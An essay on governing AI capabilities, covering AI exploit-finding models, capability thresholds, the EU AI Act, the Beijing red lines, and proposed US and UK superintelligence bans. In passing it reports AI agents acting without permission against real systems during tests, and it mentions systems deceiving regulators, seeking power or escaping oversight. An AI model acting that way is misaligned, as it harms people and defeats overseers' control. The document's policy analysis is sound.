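# Which AI capabilities a society should constrain, and how to govern power that exceeds its institutions

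## The two questions and the terms needed to discuss them

The governance of AI capabilities is the part of AI policy that deals with what AI systems can do, rather than what any one person does with them. It covers which abilities a society should accept, restrict or forbid, and how courts, legislatures and regulators can control whoever holds the abilities that remain. The subject is older than today's systems, but it became concrete in 2026 through AI's ability to find and exploit flaws in software.

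Nearly all software contains flaws, and some of them let an outsider take over the machine. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses such a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no repair exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post by the American company behind ChatGPT, describes an AI system, Astra, that finds zero-days in well-protected software and builds the exploits without a person directing each step. In tests led by outside or in-house experts, Astra took over a computer through its browser as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

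The same skill repairs software. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), a later OpenAI system found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI sent the evidence and proposed repairs to Firefox's maker, Mozilla. The first question is whether this capability should exist at all, or be available, and to whom. The second is who could govern the people who have it. A hospital with an old records system would like defenders to have the tool and extortionists not to, but it has no way of telling whether the arrangement for controlling access works. The two questions are separate, because someone may think the capability is well worth having and still think nobody is currently fit to supervise it.

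### How developers train a system, and when they learn what it can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a system, or model, starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, computers run huge amounts of text and code through the model and adjust the numbers so that it predicts the next fragment better. In post-training, developers set it tasks, score its attempts and adjust the numbers towards whatever scored well, a method called reinforcement learning. They also train it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Then they test it, add safeguards such as separate programs that watch for misuse, and release it. Most leading companies keep the numbers on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the numbers, after which nobody can withdraw the model.

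A model can learn to break into a browser without anyone programming that ability into it. Developers choose the training data and what to score, and particular skills can emerge as by-products. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model's skill at attacking software came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A system that can read a program closely enough to fix it can often see where it will break. The skill was strong enough that Anthropic withheld the model from the public, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on 7 April.

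Astra shows how late the knowledge can come. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that tests of the past few days had led it, the night before, to a conclusion: it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

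- it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI took until 1 September to decide that Astra met the threshold, partly because of the difficulty of testing it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, but a perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. OpenAI also worried that the training data might have contained the answers (contamination). Its staff therefore built a new test from 20 severe, more recent flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. While attempting this test, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of it.

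OpenAI had published the first version of its risk categories in December 2023, so it knew what to look for but not when it would find it. Some such skills are also trained deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model that the company trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. But the timing creates a problem for any rule about building models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development. A developer that learns a model's level by testing it has already done some of the development. Safeguards can be in place from the start only if the developer forecasts the level or a rule assumes the worst from the outset.

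### Capability, power, authority, legitimacy and institution

Political philosophers dispute the exact meaning of most of these words. The following senses are enough to keep the arguments apart.

A *capability* is something an AI system is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. *Use* is the exercise of a capability on a particular occasion. A locksmith who can open every front door in a town has that capability even while opening none of them. A law can address either capability or use.

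*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes that affect other people, including outcomes they would resist. The only large employer in a small town can get people to work on Sundays just by letting them know it would like them to. A capability becomes power when it is combined with tools, access and something to act on. Astra gives nobody power over a hospital while it runs on an isolated test machine, but it might if it had a network connection and a hostile user. The user need not be hostile, because the model itself might take actions nobody authorised. OpenAI plans for this as well as for misuse by attackers, and it had reason to take the possibility seriously after its agents compromised another company's systems during a test.

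*Authority* is a recognised right to decide. A football spectator who sees a foul more clearly than the referee still has no right to send the player off. Similarly, AI companies often know more than regulators. Their advice is therefore valuable, and a regulator who decides without it may decide poorly, but knowing more does not give the companies the right to decide for everyone.

*Legitimacy* is what makes an institution's use of power rightful and not merely effective. Suppose a council warden and a local bully both collect money from drivers who park on a certain street. Both are effective, but if the warden's demand is also rightful, that is because of facts about the council, such as how its members came to office, whether the charge applies to everyone, and whether drivers can appeal. People have long disagreed about which of these facts make a demand rightful.

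An *institution* is an arrangement of rules and roles that outlasts the people who fill those roles. In a school, pupils and teachers come and go, but the timetable, the examinations and the head's duties remain. *Institutional capacity* is an institution's ability to detect, understand, decide on, enforce against and correct what it governs. An institution may have only some of these abilities. In Astra's case, the company detected the capability and then said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests. A public body that first learns of a capability from the firm that built it may start late even if it has ample legal authority.

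### How the case for a ban depends on the capacity to govern

A society that faces a dangerous capability can leave it unregulated, forbid it, or build institutions strong enough to govern it. Societies often combine these options, for example through restricted access, which allows the capability but limits it to approved users. The best choice depends on how well the institutions would work, as a rough calculation shows.

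Let H be the harm the capability would do if nobody controlled it, and B its benefit. Let g be the share of the harm that institutions prevent when they permit the capability and govern its use. Let b be the share that a ban prevents, since no ban is perfect, and C the cost of enforcing it. Permission then yields B − (1 − g)H. A ban, if it forgoes the whole benefit, yields −C − (1 − b)H. The ban is better when

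(b − g) × H > B + C.

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability would cause 100 units of harm, that a ban would prevent 90% of it, and that the ban's lost benefits and enforcement costs would total 30 units. If institutions could prevent 70% of the harm without a ban, the ban would prevent only 20 more units, so permitting the capability would be better. If they could prevent only 50%, the ban would prevent 40 more units, so the ban would be better. Only governing capacity differs between these examples, so the case for a ban weakens as that capacity grows.

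An institution's capacity to govern AI is relative to the systems it governs, so an institution can fall behind without getting any worse if those systems improve. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to attack and gave it network access. These were controlled tests on weak targets, so they do not measure what the model would do to a well-run bank, but they are hard to dismiss as evidence of how fast these skills are improving. They are also evidence that public bodies can acquire some capacity to detect such changes if they set out to.

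Bans also need institutions, which their advocates tend to overlook. Officials must find out who is building what and stop them, so b also falls when capacity falls. A government too weak to supervise the users of a model may be too weak to prevent its construction. Weakness is a reason for a ban only where preventing construction is easier than policing use, and that has to be argued separately for each capability. The case for banning software exploitation is harder to make if the skill arises from training in ordinary coding. A ban that removed the skill might then remove much of the coding ability too, and B would have to include that loss.

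The sum also treats an irreparable catastrophe as just a large H, which many people reject. It has no term for the objection that nobody should hold unchecked power over others, even if they never use it. It also omits the cost of the institutions and the danger they pose. A body strong enough to control the holders of such a capability also holds power, and somebody has to govern that body.

### Joy's call for relinquishment, and the reply

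The modern form of this debate goes back to April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species. His main reason was self-replication: a machine or organism that copies itself can spread from a single error or malicious act, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought small groups could cause such disasters, because the new technologies would require knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities. He saw one realistic way out, which he called relinquishment: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" (quoted in Danaylov, 2010, *Bill Joy At TED*) by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

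John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid granted that the technologies posed a profound challenge. But they objected in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) that Joy had described a technology racing ahead while society stood still. They called this tunnel vision and held that technologies and societies develop together, each constraining the other. In another version of the reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recalled that in the 1950s futurists expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, neither of which happened.

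In terms of the sum above, Joy took g to be close to zero and Brown and Duguid expected it to rise. Their example of household reactors is good evidence against prophecy, but weaker evidence that prohibition is unnecessary than they may have wished. Cost had much to do with the absence of these reactors, but states also put reactors and their fuel under licences, inspections and outright bans. Part of the social adaptation on which Brown and Duguid relied was therefore restraint of roughly the kind Joy wanted. They also give no rate of adaptation, so their reply doesn't establish whether societies adapt within the time a particular technology allows. Joy's proposal has a gap too, since he had to assume that a ban on knowledge would hold.

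### AI capability in early December 2026

Most of the evidence of what the newest systems could do at this date came from the companies that built them. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. According to OpenAI figures reported by ETV Bharat, the model produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on a large share of the world's servers. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had produced exploits for 166 on the same testing system. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown and that independent verification remained limited.

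General-purpose models advanced in the same month. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. In an outside comparison, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. None of this shows that artificial superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks) exists.

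PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* makes the more alarming claim that GPT-6.2 gave any paying customer cyber capabilities comparable to those OpenAI had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. PYMNTS is a trade publication, and its claim leaves open how much of that capability the safeguards would let an unvetted customer use. If the claim is even partly right, the restriction lasted only about two weeks.

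The newest results concern cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data unreadable to anyone without the key. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. The standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, which are still in development and could break much of today's encryption. The new method would need a quantum computer. It is faster than older methods only for keys far larger than any in real use, and is much slower at real key sizes. Anthropic saw no practical consequences for present security systems, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics both standards rely on.

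On 2 December three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's work. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move to the new algorithms quickly. President Trump's executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish that move.

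## What exactly is forbidden, and how strictly

A prohibition on AI can apply to a capability, a use or an outcome, and each kind requires different work to enforce. To combat fraud by voice imitation, for example, a legislature could ban building systems that can copy any voice from a short recording. It could instead allow such systems but ban imitating people without their consent, or allow imitation and punish only those who use it to trick a bank's customers out of their savings.

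Punishing the outcome requires a victim, a loss and proof that the defendant caused it, so the enforcer usually arrives after the money has gone. A rule about use lets the enforcer act as soon as somebody makes the imitation, provided that a victim complains or the software's provider keeps records. A rule about capability lets the enforcer act before anyone has imitated anybody, which makes it attractive where the harm would be irreversible. But the enforcer then has to find out what a system can do, usually by testing it, and as Astra showed, a test may reveal only the minimum a system can do. Tests can also do damage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and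 people.

Legislators who distrust tests can instead regulate data centres, which are easier to measure. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. An inspector can check most of these criteria by reading the power contract and walking round the building.

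The computation used in training is nearly as convenient. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations is six times the number of adjustable numbers in the model, times the number of text fragments it learns from. For 200 billion adjustable numbers and 10 trillion fragments, this gives 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer can calculate this before training begins, so limits on inputs allow the earliest action. But they limit capability only indirectly, and as training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model.

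### Uses: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans practices that the Union considers unacceptable. For most of them, both supplying and using a system for the practice are illegal. Offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The banned practices include building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

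The entry on emotions most clearly shows how a rule about use works. An employer may not use software that infers from workers' faces whether they are bored, and a school may not use it on pupils. The rule exempts medical and safety purposes, so an airline might use much the same software to notice that a pilot is in distress. It applies only in workplaces and schools, so it doesn't cover a shop that studies its customers' faces, though other laws may. An inspector could tell very little from the software alone about whether anyone had broken Article 5, and would have to find out where it was used and for what purpose.

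The ban on manipulation also depends on outcomes. It applies only if a deceptive or subliminal technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An enforcer must therefore prove likely harm as well as the technique, which is hard to do when the technique works through many small conversations.

From 2 December 2026, amendments to the Act add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These bans are harder to classify as rules about use. Police can prosecute the person who makes such an image, but Schwab and colleagues observe that a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can generate sexual imagery of children, and that people may then generate it wherever the model is available. A rule that bound only users would not cover the developer, who is best placed to prevent the image.

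### Capabilities: from the Beijing red lines to recursive self-improvement

A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI. The first four rule out systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase their own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. The fifth rules out systems that mislead their designers or regulators about any of the other four.

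The scientists forbid a capability in one line and an action in another. On cyberattacks, no system should "be able to" do the damage by itself, so the capability alone is a violation. On power, no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly, so a system that could seek power but never did would comply. The scientists may not have intended this difference, but a regulator would have to test systems before release to enforce the line on cyberattacks, and monitor them afterwards, perhaps for years, to enforce the line on power.

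The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people backed at its launch in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers left the list to governments but gave examples of limits on use, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, and limits on what systems do, such as self-replication. Leaving the list open probably helped them gather signatures, but it postponed the harder task of deciding what to forbid.

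A civil society statement of September 2026 addressed recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. RSI is at least as much an activity as a capability, because it requires chips, electricity and a company's permission as well as a model able to do research. It also comes in degrees. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether that already violates a ban on self-improvement depends on how much human direction the ban requires, which a slogan such as "ban RSI" doesn't specify.

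Governments have so far preferred rules about how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of frontier models. They read the primary texts provision by provision for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting, and recorded the absence of such rules as a finding. Prohibitions addressed what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Only 22% of provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on what they found.

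The paper's conclusion that enforcement "waits on harm" goes a little too far, since an inspector can stop an employer's emotion software before anyone loses a job because of it. The choice of countries also explains part of the ratio. A state with no frontier developer can't inspect the laboratory where engineers set a model's capabilities, but it can regulate the banks and hospitals that use the model. And a count of provisions gives a sentence in a strategy paper the same weight as a criminal statute. Still, the result fits the difficulty of testing, because officials write rules about things they know how to observe.

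### The definition in the Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not yet released the full text. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by either of two tests. A system counts as superintelligence if it shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

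The wording changed when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces their press release from that day, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's text. An earlier American bill, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises, would have set up a federal testing programme and required it to assess superintelligence. Its definition is useful for comparison.

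| Text | Compared with humans | In how many fields | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of 3 September (Sanders and Casar) | matches or exceeds | a broad range | *or* could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release of 23 September (Orlando Advocate) | exceeds | most | *or* could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
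| Bill text (Stan) | exceeds | most | *or* could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Bill of 2025 (LegisLetter) | matches or exceeds | most | *and* acts autonomously for long periods, *and* might modify itself to escape control |

The definition in the September summary covers a great deal. Because it uses the word "match", a system only as good as a person would qualify. "Human" is unqualified and could mean a typical adult, a trained professional, the best living expert or humanity working together, which are very different standards. General-purpose chatbots on sale in 2026 can translate a Finnish contract into Spanish, explain the proof of a theorem and write a small working program, and a typical adult cannot do all three. Translation, summary, mathematics, programming and general knowledge make up a broad range of tasks, so if the comparison is with a typical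 adult, released systems fall under the definition. So would some much older systems that hardly anyone calls superintelligent.

The reading changes if "human" means a professional and the system must match professionals in each field. Current models have uneven abilities. Kan and colleagues judged GPT-6.2 Astra the best model they tested but bad at software engineering. The word "across" does not settle whether excellence in law makes up for weakness in programming. The phrase about easy modification is also hard to apply, because someone may be able to make a model much more capable by giving it better tools or removing its safeguards. A developer would have to guess how capable others could easily make the model.

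The bill's wording is better than the press release's. It covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains, which is a harder test than matching it in a broad range. It also omits the word "undermining", which matters because a good disinformation campaign arguably undermines a government. But neither version specifies which human a system should be compared with. That is a serious fault in a statute that carries up to 20 years in prison, though possibly not the one industry fears. American courts tend to resolve ambiguity in criminal law in the defendant's favour, and they can strike down an offence too vague for ordinary people to understand, so a definition that seems to cover everything might lead to no convictions.

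According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, it also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that displays even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns breaking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Stan also found self-modification in the sponsors' section-by-section summary, but there it is listed as a warning sign to watch for. A developer who relied on the summary would expect the department to call and might be prosecuted instead.

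Reason's best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, whose press release said that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI. Both statements may be true of a weak customer-service bot, but Reason has the stronger case on frontier models, at least for the cyber trait, because the evidence from Mythos Preview and Astra is hard to interpret any other way.

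Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because laws against possessing nerve agents do the same and few people oppose them. Those laws work, however, because a chemist can identify a nerve agent. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar called targeting recursive self-improvement critical to the bill, but according to Reason, the bill uses the term once and doesn't define it.

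The bill was still in committee in early November, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described it as unlikely to pass from the start. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. That bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, which the current one does not.

### The definition in Sobel's bill

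Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill with the same purpose in September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, and that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the bill, though it is considering narrower measures against risks to national security.

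ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This suits Sobel, who presents superintelligence as a threat to national security. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a court need not decide which human to use for comparison. However, it makes the offence depend on how well the state's institutions are defended. A system that could paralyse a badly defended police network might count as a superintelligence until the police repaired their software, even if it was good at nothing else. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, another of Sobel's proposals, has a narrower definition, under which a system must be able to escape human oversight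 and upend international stability as well as compromise national security.

The draft treats what comes before superintelligence in three ways. Computing power is a "precursor resource". People may keep using it, but large suppliers must keep a register of their customers and how much each receives. Four abilities, including breaking into computer systems without meaningful human direction, are "precursor skills". The minister must prescribe precautions against material improvement in these skills, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding the behaviour in training. Automated AI research is an "accelerant", and anyone who intentionally pursues it commits an offence.

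This last rule is more workable than its American counterpart because it regulates an activity rather than a capability. The Sanders–Casar bill would make a model that can automate research illegal even if nobody asks it to do any. ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to try to let AI systems carry out research to a substantial extent with "material autonomy", meaning that they shape its aims or methods without a person's approval before each material stage. An inspector could ask to see the approvals, but a laboratory could employ someone to approve everything, so the draft would need a way to check that the approver had actually reviewed the work.

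The draft treats ordinary development severely. A person can commit the main offence recklessly as well as intentionally, and an individual could receive a life sentence. If the person's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, a court must presume that there was a substantial risk. It is no defence that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind", which makes the rule about as close to a red line as a statute can come. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in coding, and this gave the model its skill at attacking software. Under the draft, Anthropic would have had to show that it gave the risk due consideration and proceeded only as a reasonable developer would.

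### Five degrees of strictness

A rule's strictness is separate from its scope. The ban on scraping facial images has no end date but will not affect most developers, while a six-month halt to all large training runs would stop the industry. Constraints on the same capability can still be ranked roughly from strictest to loosest: a permanent ban, a moratorium, a licence, restricted access, and a choice about which technology comes first. The ability to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities without human direction is a good test case because both attackers and defenders want it.

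A *permanent ban* would make it illegal to have a model with this ability. The ban would have no end date, though a later legislature could repeal it. Companies would have to destroy Astra and Mythos Preview or find a way to remove the ability from them. Software makers would lose a tool that has found dozens of serious flaws in Firefox alone. Criminals who might have misused the tool would lose it too, unless someone in another country built one. The flaws would remain, and people could still find them with enough time.

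A *moratorium* is a prohibition that ends at a date or when stated conditions are met, and how strict it is depends on those conditions. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once and resume when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions concern the department, which could fill every post and still be unable to tell whether a model can break into a browser. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* quotes a 2025 statement with stricter conditions, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories called this a prohibition, but its form is that of a moratorium, though it could last indefinitely if scientists disagree about what would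 count as safe.

A moratorium on training would freeze AI cyber skills at their present level, which already includes Astra's. The delay would help if software makers used it to fix the flaws Astra can find. A voluntary pause works the same way, except that the company can end it whenever it likes.

Under a *licence*, the burden of proof falls on the company, and development or release stays illegal until an authority permits it. Companies would need a charter after the Sanders–Casar pause. According to Roll Call, they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide reports that the department could later order a dangerous system off the internet. For the cyber skill, the final approval matters more than the plan. OpenAI needed weeks to settle Astra's level even with the model available to test, so a plan written before training could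 not have included it. An official reviewing such a plan would have to refuse it, guess, or grant permission on condition that training stops for tests at agreed points. The authority would learn about the skill during development only if it set such conditions.

Anthropic chose *restricted access* for Mythos Preview in April 2026, making the model available only to selected users. OpenAI released a version of Astra widely in September that refuses advanced cyber requests, and reserved the full capability for a small group of testers. In both cases the company, rather than a licensing authority, decided who got full access, and a hospital left off the list had no independent body to appeal to.

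The June 2026 suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models restricted people by nationality. The main merit of this test is that a passport is easy to check, but nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with an exploit. Volunteers and companies in many countries maintain the software that American hospitals run on, so the rule can exclude someone who would have fixed a flaw in it while admitting an American extortionist. The rule makes more sense if the worry is a rival state's intelligence service, though such a service has other ways to obtain an account.

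The mildest constraint is to *choose the order in which technologies are developed*. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. It does not require banning anything permanently. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He favours technologies that make defence easier than attack in software, biology and public information, and wants them widely distributed because he distrusts any central body powerful enough to choose which technologies succeed.

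An automatic exploit-finder can be used for attack or defense, so it matters who gets it first and how long they have it alone. Suppose that after defenders find a flaw, half of the remaining vulnerable machines are repaired each month. After t months the repaired share is 1 − (1/2)^t. If defenders have the tool to themselves for six months, about 98% of machines are safe when attackers get it. If they have it for two weeks, about 29% are. If PYMNTS's claim about GPT-6.2 is right, the lead is two weeks. Real repairs are slower in the places that need them most, and the hospital with the old records system may never install one.

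Restricted access can serve Bostrom's purpose, but only by giving defenders a head start. Buterin has reason to be uneasy, since it leaves the best defensive tool with a few companies and their partners. Giving the tool to everyone at once would spread control as he wants, but it would eliminate the head start. His principle is unclear when the most effective defensive tool is also a weapon.

### Whether a ban can remove one skill and leave the rest

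All the stricter options assume that one can identify a dangerous capability and remove it. Critics object that such a capability is usually a by-product of general ability, as it was in Mythos Preview. Deception poses the same problem. A system that can explain a sum to a confused child has some grasp of what the child wrongly believes, which someone could use to mislead her. If the critics are right, banning a dangerous capability in effect bans capable models, and supporters of the ban should defend it on those terms.

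Sanders and Casar's bills would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as conducting "unauthorized cyberattacks". This wording is a weakness, because whether an attack is authorised depends on permission, not on what the model can do. Security firms attack their clients' networks with permission, using the same steps as a criminal hacker. An engineer therefore can't remove a model's ability to carry out unauthorised attacks while keeping its ability to carry out authorised ones. She can train it to refuse without proof of permission, but that restricts the model's use and leaves the capability in place.

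Dangerous knowledge can sometimes be separated from a model's useful abilities. In a 2025 study called *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject while preserving their other abilities. The missing material was also hard to teach them later, even with extensive training. However, the models were small, and they could still use such information if someone supplied it in the request. The result is encouraging for dangers that consist largely of rare knowledge, but it applies poorly to cyberattacks, where the relevant text is ordinary code and most of the danger lies in reasoning about it.

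ControlAI's draft requires the prescribed precautions to deal with capabilities, most obviously coding, that are harmless themselves but likely to produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill. The minister must also set out evidence that the precautions go no further than the threat demands, and review it at least every six months. Harmless and dangerous skills would still be hard to separate, but someone would have to publicly state and regularly defend a figure for how much coding ability the country should give up. I think that is the right place for the argument, though no such figure exists.

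A society can also forbid an activity without forbidding the ability to do it. A company whose model could run a research programme by itself can still choose not to let it. This works for recursive self-improvement, which needs a large organisation, many chips and several months, all of which leave traces. It does little against cyberattacks, which a single user with a stolen account may be able to carry out in an evening.

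Some defenders of a ban accept the objection and would limit general ability if nobody can separate the skill from it. The Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations does this, and it applies regardless of what a model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above the same figure poses systemic risk, and by outside estimates OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023. A halt at that level would therefore stop successors to models that millions of people have used for years, along with whatever those successors would have contributed to medicine or software repair. Anyone who proposes such a halt has to count those losses among the consequences of removing the one skill.

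## Forbidding a capability because it might cause a catastrophe

A society would give up a great deal under a ban that limits general ability, so anyone who proposes one needs a strong reason. The usual reason is that the capability might cause a disaster from which nobody could recover. Advocates of a ban can't prove this in advance, and they argue that waiting for proof would be reckless because it might come only when the disaster happens.

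This reasoning relies on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a grave threat before anyone has proven it. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, so a government could sign it and still do very little. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also relies on the principle, though Carter and Peterson find it unhelpfully vague as a decision rule. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) gives a much stronger version, under which society should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way.

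The case for banning an AI capability needs more than the Rio version but can manage with less than the strong one. Set out in full, it runs:

1. The capability might cause a harm that nobody could reverse.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate how probable that harm is.
3. Society can tolerate going without the capability's benefits.
4. When all this is true, society may take the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
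5. The worst outcome of forbidding the capability is less bad than the worst outcome of permitting it.
6. Therefore, society may forbid the capability.

Advocates tend to go straight from the first three premises to the conclusion. Premise 4 is a decision rule that philosophers call maximin, which selects the option with the best worst-case outcome. Premise 5 is a claim about how bans work in practice, and is the premise most likely to be false. The conclusion is that society may forbid the capability, not that it must.

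### Jonas's priority for the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known defence of this approach in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology could have vast effects and forecasts of them conflict, decision-makers should give priority to the worse forecast, even if it is no more probable than the better one.

Jonas had two main reasons. The first was that evolution proceeds by small steps, so one mistake rarely ruins the whole, whereas modern technology makes large changes quickly and leaves little time to correct them. The second was that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. He did allow leaders to risk everything to avert a supreme evil, such as the destruction of their nation, but not to gain a supreme good.

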